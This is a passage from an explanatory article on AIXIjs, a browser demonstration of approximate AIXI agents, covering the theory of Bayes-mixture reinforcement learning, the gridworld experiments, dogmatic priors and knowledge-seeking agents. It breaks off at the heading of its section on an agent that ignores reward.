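# AIXIjs and the 2017 Survey of Universal Reinforcement Learning Agents

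## What AIXIjs is and the theory it puts on screen

AIXIjs is an open-source JavaScript program that runs small, approximate versions of AIXI and its main variants in a web browser. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a theoretical model of an ideally rational learning agent. It belongs to universal reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward and assume as little as possible about their environment. AIXI itself can't be run, because its definition includes quantities that no computer can calculate. AIXIjs puts the approximate versions in a small maze, where the user can watch them look for reward.

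### The project

John Aslanides wrote the program for a master's thesis at the Australian National University. According to *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), the work ran from March to October 2016, and the supervisors were Hutter and Jan Leike, who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and supervised over Skype. Sean Lamont, a second-year undergraduate, wrote many of the visualisations under Aslanides's supervision, and Aslanides wrote the rest of the code.

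The thesis appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2017. A conference paper, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), followed the same year at IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in Melbourne. It surveys the agents, reports selected experiments and briefly describes the software. Also in 2017, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues extended the program so that a user can choose how strongly an agent prefers near rewards to distant ones.

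Aslanides intended the program to introduce newcomers to the field, which the thesis calls general reinforcement learning, and to let researchers demonstrate new theoretical results at conferences and workshops. It was also meant to let them run empirical studies of AIXI's variants in small environments, and to serve as an open-source reference implementation of the agents. Most of the variants had existed only as definitions and proofs scattered over a dozen papers. Theorists had proposed them after showing that AIXI explores too little and can do badly with an unlucky choice of starting beliefs.

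### What the user sees

AIXIjs is a static website, so the browser downloads the files and does all the computing on the user's machine. The code is about 6,000 lines long, and the whole site, including libraries, fonts and images, is less than two megabytes. Aslanides modeled the teaching side on REINFORCEjs, Andrej Karpathy's 2015 set of browser demonstrations of reinforcement learning, and the research side on OpenAI Gym, a 2016 toolkit that gives many test environments a common interface. JavaScript is an odd language for research code, and Aslanides complains that its functions silently accept missing values and that browsers differ in the details. But it lets anyone repeat an experiment by opening a web page.

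The AIXIjs site opens on an About page that explains the theory informally. A second tab lists the demos, each with a thumbnail, title and short description. Before running a demo, the user can adjust parameters such as the size of the maze, the number of turns and the number of steps the agent plans ahead. The simulation takes between a few seconds and a minute, during which three plots show the average reward per turn, the information gain (the fall in the uncertainty of the agent's beliefs) and the share of the maze explored. The user can then replay any part of the run.

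The maze picture is probably the most instructive thing on the screen, because it shows the agent's beliefs as well as its position. In the standard demo, a robot named Roger searches for a tile that dispenses reward. Tiles are a darker green where the agent thinks the reward is more likely to be. As Roger crosses tiles and finds nothing, their green fades and the unvisited parts of the maze darken.

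The AIXIjs project looks finished, or at least dormant. As of March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the repository as created on 25 February 2016 and last changed on 19 July 2020, with 149 stars and 28 forks. Aslanides's repository page shows 889 commits, five contributors, a GPL licence and no packaged releases. Two items that the thesis lists as future work, a variant called optimistic AIXI and a more general learning model, are still missing from the page's feature list.

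A copy of AIXIjs is online on Hutter's website, and the program should still run. It needs no server, and Aslanides, Lamont and Leike bundle the main libraries with the site. The page fetches only its equation-typesetting library from outside. Aslanides tested the program only on 2016 versions of Chrome and recommends that browser.

### Turns, percepts and histories

In both the theory and the code, the agent and environment take turns. On turn t, the agent chooses an action a_t, then the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. The history h_t is the sequence of all actions and percepts before turn t. A policy π(a_t | h_t) gives the probability of each action given the history. An environment ν(e_t | h_t a_t) gives the probability of each percept given the history and the action just taken.

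The program follows these definitions closely. An agent needs two functions, one to select an action and one to learn from the resulting percept. An environment needs three functions, which carry out an action, produce a percept, and return the probability the environment assigns to any given percept. The third function lets an environment serve as a hypothesis as well as a world, so an agent can hold a hundred candidate environments in memory and check how well each one predicted the latest percept.

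Most work in reinforcement learning simplifies the problem with three assumptions, and universal reinforcement learning drops them all. The first is the Markov assumption, that the present situation contains everything relevant to what happens next, as a chess position nearly does. Without it, any detail of the history may matter. The second is full observability, that the agent sees the whole state of the environment. Roger senses only whether the four neighbouring tiles are walls, so two distant corridors can look exactly alike to him. One can always describe such a world as Markov with respect to some hidden state, as Aslanides and colleagues do, but this is little help to an agent that cannot see the state. The third is ergodicity, which means roughly that no mistake is permanent, because the agent can always get back to where it was. A world without it may contain traps, and an agent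 that does not know where they are cannot safely try everything once. On the About page for *AIXIjs*, Aslanides traces many of the field's negative results to this difficulty.

Without those assumptions, the agents in AIXIjs must plan afresh on every turn. An ordinary learning algorithm can store an estimate of how good a state is and look it up when it returns to that state. The agents in AIXIjs can't do this because they work with histories, which never recur, since each turn makes the history longer.

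The theory still assumes that time advances in discrete steps, that the sets of actions and percepts are finite, and that the agent stands outside its environment instead of being part of it. The agents in AIXIjs learn by updating probabilities over a list of possible environments, and the theory requires the true environment to be on the list. Aslanides calls this the only strong assumption in the set-up. It is easy to satisfy in a maze that the programmer has built, but much harder to defend for an agent in the real world unless the list is enormous.

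### Value

An agent that takes the largest immediate reward at each turn often earns less in total, so the theory scores policies by their long-run reward. Because a plain sum over an endless future would usually be infinite, the theory multiplies each future reward by a discount weight γ_k, and the weights must add up to a finite number. The usual choice is geometric discounting. With the factor of 0.99 that Aslanides used in the experiments, a reward 100 turns away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

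The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after history h_t, is the expected discounted sum of rewards from then on:

V(π, ν, h_t) = expected value of γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} r_{t+2} + ⋯

The score is an expectation because both the environment and the policy may involve chance. A policy is optimal for ν if no other policy has a higher score.

### Learning: the Bayes mixture

An agent that does not know its environment needs some way to hold several possibilities in mind. The agents in AIXIjs do it with a model class M, the set of environments that they consider possible, and a weight w_ν for each environment ν in the set, equal to the agent's current belief that ν is the true one. The average of their predictions under these weights is the Bayes mixture ξ:

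ξ(e) = Σ w_ν ν(e), summed over every ν in M

After each percept e the agent revises every weight by Bayes' rule:

w_ν ← w_ν ν(e) / ξ(e)

An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave the percept a lower one. Suppose an agent stands on a tile and gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses, that the tile pays out three times in four and that it never pays out. The agent waits a turn and gets nothing. The first hypothesis gave that outcome a probability of 0.25 and the second gave it 1, so the mixture gave it 0.625. The weights move to 0.2 and 0.8. If the tile had paid out, the second hypothesis's weight would have dropped to zero.

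A weight of zero can never rise, because evidence changes a weight by multiplying it. The starting weights, which together form the prior, must therefore all be above zero. Aslanides reports that an agent that has ruled out the truth is informally said to be in "Bayes Hell".

### AIμ, AIξ and AIXI

The three central agents differ only in what they know or believe. AIμ knows the true environment, written μ, and follows the optimal policy for it. It serves as a benchmark.

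AIξ does not know μ, so it plans in the mixture ξ instead. It can do this because ξ, like an environment, turns histories and actions into probabilities of percepts. The agent follows the policy with the highest value in ξ and updates the mixture's weights as real percepts come in. The model class, prior and discount determine its behaviour, up to ties between equally good actions.

AIXI is AIξ with the widest model class on offer, all computable environments, and a particular prior:

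w_ν = 2^(-K(ν))

K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of ν on a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Under AIXI's prior, each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. The agent keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence, which Aslanides associates with Epicurus, and favours the simpler ones, as Ockham advised.

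No algorithm can compute K for every input. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program eventually prints, and some of those run forever without giving any sign that they will. AIXI is therefore incomputable, however fast the hardware.

### The expectimax formula

Written out, the value that AIξ tries to achieve is the limit, as the horizon m goes to infinity, of

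max_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} ⋯ max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (γ_t r_t + ⋯ + γ_m r_m) × ξ(e_t | h_t a_t) × ⋯ × ξ(e_m | h_m a_m)

It is easiest to read from the inside. The bracket is the discounted reward that the agent would collect along one particular imagined future, from turn t to turn m. The factors after it multiply out to the probability that the mixture gives to the percepts in that future. Each Σ adds up over the percepts that might come back, because the agent does not control them. Each max picks the best action, because the agent does control that. The two alternate in the order of play, so the agent chooses each later action in the knowledge of the percepts that came before it. The action that AIξ takes now is the one that wins the outermost max. (In print, Aslanides and colleagues stop the product at the turn of each reward. Read literally, that would count early rewards too many times; carrying it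 through to m gives each future its proper probability.)

The name "expectimax" comes from this alternation of expectation and maximum. Expectimax generalises minimax, the classic method for games such as chess, in which the opponent's move takes the place of the Σ.

The formula also gives the agent a reason to explore. Each ξ(e_j | h_j a_j) uses the weights that the agent would have after the imagined history h_j, so the plan accounts for what the agent would learn along the way. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 6, and another gives either 10 every time or nothing ever, with equal probability. Over two turns without discounting, the safe lever yields 12. Trying the uncertain lever first yields 5 on average, and the agent then knows which lever is better and collects either 10 or 6, for an average total of 13. The agent therefore tries the uncertain lever, although its expected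 reward on the first turn is lower. An agent that planned with frozen beliefs would value the same experiment at 11 and choose the safe lever. Aslanides thinks that the literature does not stress enough that planning should account for future learning. AIXIjs does this by updating the agent's beliefs inside every simulated future.

For AIXI, we can write the same formula with programs in place of environments. The mixture then becomes a sum over every program that outputs the percepts when given the agent's actions, and a program of length l contributes 2^(-l) to the sum.

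Even with a small mixture, exact calculation is infeasible. Roger has five actions and 48 conceivable percepts, so each extra turn multiplies the number of futures to consider by up to 240, giving as many as 190 trillion after six turns.

### What came before, and what the authors claimed

An earlier program, MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues published in 2011, also approximates AIXI. It replaces both of the impossible parts. It learns with context-tree weighting, a data-compression method that mixes predictors that look back only a limited number of steps, giving more weight to the simpler ones. It plans by sampling imagined futures at random instead of adding up all of them. AIXIjs uses the same planner but not the learning method, which Aslanides judged too slow for a demonstration that has to show results within about a hundred turns.

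The abstract of the 2017 paper states that no one had yet studied these agents' behaviour empirically. In the introduction, Aslanides and colleagues claim more narrowly that, apart from the work on MC-AIXI-CTW, their experiments are the only non-trivial ones on AIXI and the only ones of any kind on its variants. The narrower claim is more accurate because it takes the earlier work into account. They also present the software and the survey, which puts the agents into one notation, as contributions in their own right.

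The 2017 survey presents its algorithms as models of rational behaviour that are "not intended to be efficient or practical reinforcement learning algorithms". It does not offer them as competitors to the deep-learning systems of the time, which had already beaten people at Go and at many Atari games. The repository lists its basic agent as "Bayes (AIXI)" and the plots call it MC-AIXI, but it is actually AIξ with a model class that typically holds between five and a hundred environments, while AIXI's is infinite. A poor score for that agent in a maze may come from the theory, the small model class or the rough planning, and it can be hard to tell which.

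## How AIXIjs approximates AIXI in a small maze

To run a version of AIXI in a browser, Aslanides needed a world small enough to simulate, a set of hypotheses small enough to store, and a way to plan without evaluating every possible future. The choice of each affects how well the agents do, sometimes more than the theory does.

### The maze

The gridworld is a square grid of tiles. Roger starts in the top left corner, and on each turn he moves up, down, left or right, or stands still. He then receives a reward and his four wall readings, one bit for each neighbouring tile. He loses 1 point for a turn on an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. On a dispenser tile, he gains 100 points with a fixed probability θ and otherwise loses 1 point.

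Dispensers also look like empty tiles, so Roger can identify one only by standing on it until it gives a reward. If θ is 0.75, a dispenser gives nothing on one turn in four, so a single turn without a reward doesn't rule a tile out. Some mazes also contain traps, which look empty too. Once the agent enters a trap, it can never leave and receives the wall penalty every turn.

The program generates mazes at random and checks that a path leads from the start to the dispenser with the highest θ. Given enough time, the best policy is to walk to that dispenser and stay there, which earns about 75 points a turn if θ = 0.75. In a maze with several dispensers, an agent that has found one must decide whether to keep looking for a better one.

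### Two ways to be uncertain about a maze

There are too many possible mazes for the model class to include them all, though that would be the natural choice. With only two tile types, a 6 by 6 grid allows 2^36 mazes, or about 69 billion. Aslanides points out that a laptop with eight gigabytes of memory has about 64 billion bits, which is less than one bit per maze. A 10 by 10 grid allows about 10^30 mazes.

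He considered keeping a random sample of the mazes, but the agent ruled out so many at once that the demos were dull as well as slow. In another version, the agent knew the maze but not where it started. It worked out its position from the wall readings within a few turns and then had no reason to explore. It did very badly if the dispenser was too far away for its planner to reach.

The most frequently used model class is the dispenser-location model, M_loc. The agent knows where the walls are, that there is only one dispenser, and how often it gives a reward. It doesn't know which open tile the dispenser is on, so M_loc contains one environment per open tile, and the agent usually starts by treating them as equally likely. All of these environments have the same walls, so the agent learns only from rewards, not from its wall readings.

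Suppose four candidate tiles remain, each with a weight of 0.25, and θ is 0.75. The agent spends a turn on one of them and gets no reward. That outcome has a probability of 0.25 if the dispenser is on this tile and 1 if it is elsewhere, so the mixture gives it a probability of 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8125. Bayes' rule cuts the tile's weight to 0.0625 / 0.8125, or about 0.077, and raises the other three to about 0.308 each. A second unrewarded turn cuts the tile's weight to about 0.020. A reward would instead raise it to 1 and leave the agent nothing more to learn, because under the other three hypotheses this tile never gives a reward.

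M_loc grows quickly with the number of dispensers. A maze with 70 open tiles needs 70 hypotheses for one dispenser and 54,740 for three.

The Dirichlet model, M_Dirichlet, keeps a separate tally for each tile instead of a list of mazes. The tally counts the evidence that the tile is empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, and the probability of each type is its share of the tally. A Dirichlet distribution is the standard way to turn such counts into beliefs about probabilities. The count for walls starts at zero, so one wall reading settles whether a tile is a wall. Aslanides chose this because an agent that stayed unsure about the walls would also lose track of its own position, and working out a map and one's position on it at the same time is a hard problem in robotics.

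Once the agent knows that a tile is not a wall, it starts with one count for "empty" and one for "dispenser". After n unrewarded turns there, the probability that the tile is empty is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

The agent's belief in a dispenser therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and then to 1/4, much more slowly than in the M_loc example, and never reaches zero. A payout on one tile also doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the others. The agent can therefore learn the layout, the number of dispensers and their payout rates, all of which M_loc fixes in advance.

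Updating M_Dirichlet takes no more computation in a large maze than in a small one, so Aslanides and colleagues recommend it for large grids. In mazes of the size used in the experiments, though, Aslanides found it significantly slower than M_loc, because generating each percept takes more computation.

### Planning with ρUCT

To choose its actions, an agent in AIXIjs uses ρUCT, a search method that Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, introduced for the earlier program MC-AIXI-CTW. It is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a family of methods that became popular in computer Go. The search spends most of its samples on the promising futures. On each turn it works as follows:

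1. Start from the present history. If the search has not yet tried some action here, pick an untried one at random. Otherwise pick the action with the highest score under the formula below.
2. Draw a percept from the agent's model. With M_loc, this means drawing a dispenser location according to the current weights and generating the percept that this maze would give. Update the simulated agent's beliefs.
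3. Repeat until the simulation reaches a history that is new to the search. From there, act at random until the simulation is m turns deep, where m is the planning horizon.
4. Add up the simulated rewards and include them in the running average for each action along the path.
5. Restore the agent's real beliefs and start again. When the samples run out, take the action with the highest average.

The score of action a after history h is

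V̂(ha) / (m (r_max − r_min)) + C √(log T(h) / T(ha))

V̂(ha) is the average simulated return from taking a. The search divides it by the largest possible spread of returns, which in the maze is 6 × 110 = 660 points for a horizon of six turns. An agent that generates its own rewards has to estimate this spread. T(h) is the number of simulations that have reached h, and T(ha) is the number of those that then took a. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has seldom tried, scaled by the constant C.

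For example, suppose C is 1 and 100 simulations have reached a history. Of these, 60 took one action and 10 took another. With natural logarithms, the bonuses are about 0.28 and 0.68. The search will try the rarer action next unless the more common action's average is at least 265 points higher.

In the worst case, the work per turn is proportional to the product of the number of samples, the horizon, the number of environments in the mixture and the number of actions. With 600 samples, a horizon of six turns, 100 environments and five actions, that is 1.8 million basic steps per turn. On a 3 GHz desktop computer, Aslanides's run of 200 turns took about ten seconds, and he estimates that planning takes well over 99% of the running time.

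The search wastes many of its samples on plans that go round in circles. It tracks histories rather than positions, so when a step left followed by a step right brings Roger back to where he was, it treats the result as a new situation.

### How far ahead the agent should look

The effective horizon measures how far ahead an agent needs to plan, given its discounting. It is the smallest number of turns H such that the discount weight beyond H is at most a fraction ε of the total. With geometric discounting, the fraction beyond H is γ^H. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the effective horizon is 299 turns.

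In the experiments, the agents typically plan six turns ahead. Those turns hold only about 6% of the discount weight, and the planner ignores the rest. Aslanides and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the agents short-sighted and their behaviour often erratic. They also use the planning horizon, m, in place of the effective horizon in algorithms that call for one. This is a particular problem for Thompson sampling, an agent that acts on one hypothesis at a time.

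A short horizon hurts AIξ's performance in the maze less than one would expect from these figures. Any unexplored tile might hold the dispenser, so there is usually some expected reward nearby. Aslanides found that a horizon of two turns is often enough in mazes with few dead ends, because the agent can move from one promising tile to the next.

### AIμ against AIξ

Most of the experiments use a 10 by 10 maze with one dispenser (θ = 0.75), 600 samples per turn, a horizon of six, a discount factor of 0.99 and equal starting weights. Each result is an average over 50 runs. In the thesis, a run usually lasts 200 turns, and every run uses the same maze. A reward-seeking agent's score is its average reward per turn since the start of the run.

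As expected, AIμ, which knows where the dispenser is, beat AIξ with M_loc by a large margin. AIξ's results varied widely between runs. Aslanides attributes this to the dispenser's randomness and to the maze, which has many wrong turns and the dispenser in a corner. The agent found the dispenser early in some runs, late in others and perhaps not at all in some.

AIμ itself scored below the theoretical optimum. It has nothing to learn, so Aslanides attributes the gap to the planner's circular plans. Part of the gap may come from how he calculates the optimum. For a dispenser D tiles from the start, he gives the optimal average reward after t turns as 75 − D/t, which counts dispenser reward even for the turns the agent spends walking there. If D is 10, this overstates the optimal average by 3.75 points per turn at turn 200, and by more earlier on.

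Aslanides and colleagues also found that AIξ did worse with a dispenser that always dispenses reward (θ = 1) than with one that does so three-quarters of the time. This is odd, because a reliable dispenser is easier to recognise. They attribute the result to the agent ruling out tiles so quickly that few hypotheses remain, which makes planning difficult with a short horizon. Presumably there is often no candidate tile within six steps for the agent to head towards.

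### Testing the planner

Aslanides tested the planner separately by using it with AIμ, so that no learning was involved. In the standard maze, AIμ's reward approached the optimum as the number of samples grew. With very few samples, the agent never reached the dispenser, although it knew the dispenser's location. He suggests 400 samples as a realistic baseline and expects AIξ to need more, because sampling from a mixture adds noise. Changing the horizon alone made little difference, since a fixed number of samples covers a smaller share of the possible futures as the horizon grows.

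He tested the search constant C in a second environment, the chain. The agent sees its position on the chain and has two actions. One gives 4 points immediately and sends the agent back to the start. The other moves it one step along and gives nothing, except that every sixth consecutive step gives 1,000 points. Always moving along the chain averages about 167 points a turn, compared with 4 for always taking the immediate reward.

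With C at 0.01, AIμ settled for the 4 points because the search had found a decent action and hardly tried anything else. At 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 the agent behaved optimally, and at 1, 5 and 10 it found the large reward but not reliably. The maze experiments use higher values than the best ones here. The default in the thesis's planner tests is 1, and the 2017 paper gives √2 as the usual setting. These values may still suit the maze, where the rewards have a different scale, but none of the reported tests varies C there.

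### A conflict over the two models

The thesis and the paper both compare AIξ with M_loc to AIξ with M_Dirichlet, and they reach opposite conclusions.

| AIξ with M_Dirichlet, relative to M_loc | Thesis (Aslanides) | Paper (Aslanides and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | "considerably worse" in average reward | "significantly better" |
| Variance of reward | lower | higher in the long run |
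| Share of maze explored | larger | larger |
| Length of runs | usually 200 turns | not stated |

The maze size, θ, number of runs, samples, horizon and discount factor are the same in the two standard setups. The paper scores a reward-seeking agent by its reward, so "better" should mean more reward. The paper's figure plots both reward and exploration. The paper doesn't state whether it uses the thesis's maze. According to the paper, both agents stopped exploring "quite early on", at around turn 150, so its runs may have been longer than 200 turns.

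The thesis and the paper both report that an agent with M_Dirichlet sometimes finds the dispenser and then leaves it, because its model still gives other tiles a good chance of providing reward. In the thesis, Aslanides treats this as a drawback, since the agent has more to learn and gives up reward to learn it. In the paper, Aslanides and colleagues treat the extra exploration as protection against getting stuck with a poor option. But the paper's picture of a 20 by 20 maze shows an agent with M_Dirichlet that has settled for one dispenser and missed a better one.

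The paper refers readers to the thesis for more results but doesn't mention the disagreement. I would not rely on either ranking until someone reruns the comparison. The finding that M_Dirichlet leads to more exploration does look solid, though.

### The dogmatic prior

The prior can matter more than the model class. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that a bad prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy, even if the prior gives every computable environment some weight.

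Their theorem concerns universal mixtures, which are Bayes mixtures that give every computable environment a positive weight. Values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ such that, after any history consistent with π, the action π prescribes is the only optimal one under ξ′, as long as the value of continuing with π under ξ is greater than ε.

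The proof builds an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, and pays zero forever once it deviates. Leike and Hutter call this permanent zero "hell". The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so experience can't change their relative weights. The weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) and that of ξ at ε/(1 + ε). Deviating from π yields no reward if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is true, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is worth more than ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent assigns about 99% probability to deviation leading to hell, and it follows π as long as doing so is worth more than 0.01.

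An agent that only predicts a sequence doesn't have this problem, because it receives the same data whatever it believes. For a computable sequence without randomness, a poor universal prior causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. AIXI chooses its own data, so a dogmatic prior stops it from collecting the evidence that would correct the prior. The theorem doesn't show that a natural prior would be this bad. Leike and Hutter write of "unlucky or adversarial choices", but they also report that nobody knows how to single out a natural prior.

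Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to model classes that don't contain the mixture. The adapted proof pairs each environment with a modified copy that punishes any departure from π, and the prior gives the copy far more weight than the original.

In the AIXIjs demo, Aslanides gave AIξ a prior under which the tiles next to its starting corner are very probably traps, although the maze has none. The agent loses 1 point each turn it waits, but it expects a trap to make it lose 5 points a turn forever, so it stays in the corner for the whole run and never earns a positive reward. It would discover its mistake if it took one step. The demo is close to an example in slides by Leike (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, where a lazy policy does nothing forever.

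### Changing how the agent discounts

All of these maze experiments use geometric discounting. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) used their extension of AIXIjs to test three discount functions on AIμ in the chain environment, with the same rewards of 4 and 1,000.

An agent is time-consistent if it later does what it earlier planned to do. Geometric discounting is time-consistent because the relative weight of two future rewards never changes. Hyperbolic discounting, which some researchers think describes human choices, weights a reward d turns away by 1/(1 + κd). It is inconsistent because the relative weights change as the rewards get closer. Power discounting weights a reward at turn t by t^(−β), with t counted from the start of the agent's life. It is consistent, but the effective horizon grows as the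 agent ages.

With geometric discounting, the agent took the small reward at factors of 0.4 and below, scoring 792 points over 200 turns. At 0.6 and above it always took the large reward and scored 33,000, and at 0.5 it wavered between the two. Lamont and colleagues set the search constant to 0.01, the value at which Aslanides's agent had missed the large reward, but they used 10,000 samples and a horizon of ten.

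The hyperbolic agent procrastinated at κ = 1.8. Each turn, it planned to take the 4 points once more and then set off for the 1,000, but on the next turn it made the same plan again. It was consistent at the other values of κ. Lamont and colleagues describe the agent as short-sighted below 1.8 and far-sighted above it in the full paper, but report the reverse in the abstract. If the formula is correct, the abstract must be right, because a larger κ shrinks distant rewards more.

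The power-discounting agent, with β = 1.01, took the small reward for about 100 turns, then alternated, and finally pursued only the large one. It collected 15,412 points. Lamont and colleagues attribute the change in behavior to a growing horizon.

An exact planner using these formulas would not produce these results. At κ = 1.8, setting off at once is worth 1,000/(1 + 1.8 × 5) = 100 points, and waiting a turn first is worth 4 + 1,000/(1 + 1.8 × 6), or about 89. With a ten-turn horizon, procrastination should begin only when κ reaches about 8. Under power discounting, the large reward is worth about 164 points on the first turn and six small ones are worth about 10, so the agent should be far-sighted from the start. Hyperbolic discounting can cause procrastination, but the approximate search probably determined when each behaviour appeared in these runs. Lamont and colleagues warn that reproducing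 the hyperbolic results in other versions of AIXIjs may require different search settings.

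## Agents that seek knowledge, and the wireheading demo

AIXIjs lets a programmer change what counts as a reward, as well as the discount function. A utility agent has a function u that gives a number to each history, and it maximises the expected discounted sum of u instead of rewards. AIξ is the special case in which u returns the reward in the latest percept. In the code, Aslanides builds the agents below from AIξ by rewriting one line, the function that turns a percept into a utility. These agents learn and plan exactly as AIξ does.

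Knowledge-seeking agents get their utility from surprise or from learning. Unlike reward-seeking agents, they don't have to decide when to stop exploring and collect the rewards they have found, so theorists can use them to study exploration on its own.

### Three knowledge-seekers

Laurent Orseau proposed the Square and Shannon agents in 2011, and later the Kullback-Leibler agent for environments that involve chance. Aslanides and colleagues define the three by their utilities for a percept e:

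- Square: u = −ξ(e)
- Shannon: u = −log ξ(e)
- Kullback-Leibler: u = Ent(w before e) − Ent(w after e)

Here ξ(e) is the probability that the agent's mixture assigned to the percept it received. A percept with probability 1/2 is worth −0.5 to the Square agent and 1 bit to the Shannon agent. A percept with probability 1/8 is worth −0.125 and 3 bits, so both agents prefer less probable percepts.

Ent(w) is the entropy of the agent's beliefs, −Σ w_ν log w_ν, which is zero when the agent is certain. The Kullback-Leibler agent's utility is the information gain, or the reduction in this entropy. If four tiles are equally likely to hold the dispenser, the entropy is 2 bits, and a payout that reveals the right tile gives the agent a utility of 2 bits.

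Two of these formulas are wrong on the program's About page, where Aslanides omits the minus sign from the Shannon utility and reverses the two terms of the Kullback-Leibler utility. Taken literally, the first formula would produce an agent that seeks the most predictable percepts, and the second would produce an agent that tries to become less certain.

### Uncertainty and noise

An agent can fail to predict a percept because it doesn't know which environment it is in, or because the environment itself is random. The Shannon agent's expected utility is the entropy of its predictions, which splits into exactly these two parts:

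Ent(ξ) = expected information gain + Σ w_ν Ent(ν)

The last term is the average randomness of the environments in the model class. The Shannon agent gets utility from both terms, while the Kullback-Leibler agent gets it only from the information gain. If every environment in the class is deterministic, the last term is zero and the two agents have the same expected utility for the next percept.

Suppose that a tile shows one of 1,024 symbols at random each turn, and the agent already knows this. Each symbol has a probability of 1/1,024, so the Shannon agent gets 10 bits every turn. The Square agent gets about −0.001, which is close to its maximum. The Kullback-Leibler agent gets nothing, because all the hypotheses gave the symbol the same probability and the agent's weights on them don't change. Now suppose that the tile always shows the same symbol and the agent doesn't know which. The Shannon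 and Kullback-Leibler agents both get 10 bits from the first look and nothing from later ones.

Orseau proved that, given enough time, the Square and Shannon agents approach the best achievable value of their own utilities in deterministic environments. The Kullback-Leibler agent does so in random environments as well.

The "Hooked on noise" demo shows the difference. A tile next to the agent's starting corner flashes random colours and gives no reward. Aslanides gave the tile so many possible percepts that each is less likely than anything the agent expects to meet elsewhere. The Square and Shannon agents stay to watch it and explore almost nothing, while the Kullback-Leibler agent walks past and explores normally.

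He built this maze to defeat the two agents, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how often it would matter. The dispenser in the standard maze is also a source of noise, though nobody put it there as a trap.

### Exploration in the standard maze

Aslanides ran all three agents in the standard maze and measured the percentage of reachable tiles each had visited after 200 turns. The figures are means over 50 runs, plus or minus one standard deviation.

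| Agent | M_Dirichlet | M_loc |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kullback-Leibler | 98.8 ± 0.93 | 77.2 ± 20.6 |
| Square | 86.9 ± 7.8 | 66.2 ± 27.4 |
| Shannon | 72.7 ± 10.0 | 65.9 ± 29.6 |

All three agents explore less with M_loc, because the first payout rules out every hypothesis but one. Every action is then worth zero to the Kullback-Leibler agent, so the program chooses among them at random and the agent wanders. For the other two agents, the dispenser is the only unpredictable thing left in the maze. With a payout rate of 0.75, it yields the Shannon agent about 0.81 bits a turn, while every other tile yields nothing, so both agents stay on the dispenser for the rest of the run.

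The collapse also explains the large standard deviations. An agent that finds the dispenser early ends its deliberate exploration with most of the maze unseen, while one that finds it late may have seen nearly everything by then. The Kullback-Leibler agent's 11-point lead with M_loc is not very impressive, since it is only a little over twice its standard error. Aslanides attributes at least part of the lead to the random walk.

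With M_Dirichlet there is no such collapse, so the agent still has a reason to explore. Even after it has visited every tile, it can still refine its estimates of them. The Kullback-Leibler agent had seen over 90% of the maze after 100 turns on average, though the speed probably depends on the maze. In a run pictured by Aslanides and colleagues, the same kind of agent found the dispenser early and ignored it, but it apparently explored much more slowly, since the picture in which it has seen over 90% of the maze is from turn 440.

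### The trouble with unlimited surprise

The Shannon agent's score with M_Dirichlet is odd, because the Shannon and Square agents both seek improbable percepts and did equally well with M_loc. Aslanides suspects the planner is the cause, because ρUCT needs the highest and lowest possible utility per turn to scale its estimates.

For the Square agent these are 0 and −1. For the Kullback-Leibler agent with equal starting weights, Aslanides uses zero and the entropy of the prior, which is about 6.1 bits for 70 tiles. (The lower limit holds only on average. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the dispenser is on its tile and 10% sure that it is on another. One unrewarded turn raises the entropy from 0.47 to 0.89 bits, so the information gain is negative.)

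The Shannon agent's utility, −log ξ(e), grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. This violates the thesis's definition of a utility agent, which requires u to be bounded, and with an unbounded u there may be no optimal policy. Aslanides therefore capped the utility at 1,000 bits. Only a percept with a probability below about 10^−301, which is close to the smallest number JavaScript can represent, would exceed that cap.

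The ceiling is safe, but it makes the search inefficient. Suppose a simulated plan brings 10 bits on each of six turns. Its value term in the search formula is 60/6,000, or 0.01. The search bonuses of an often-tried and a rarely tried action can easily differ by 0.4, which outweighs the value term, so the search spreads its samples almost evenly over good and bad plans. If the ceiling were too low, one very improbable percept could make the value term swamp the bonus.

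Aslanides also suggests that the Shannon agent chases ever less likely payouts, but the attraction of these payouts fades. With M_Dirichlet, the chance of a payout on a tile falls roughly as 1/(v + 2) after v unrewarded turns, while the surprise it would bring grows only logarithmically. The probability times the surprise is 0.33 bits after 8 unrewarded turns and 0.07 after 98. The high ceiling is the more likely explanation, although it did not visibly harm the Shannon agent with M_loc. A rerun with a ceiling of perhaps 20 bits would be an easy test. Aslanides leaves open whether the planner could adjust the range as it runs.

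### An agent that ignores reward and earns more of it

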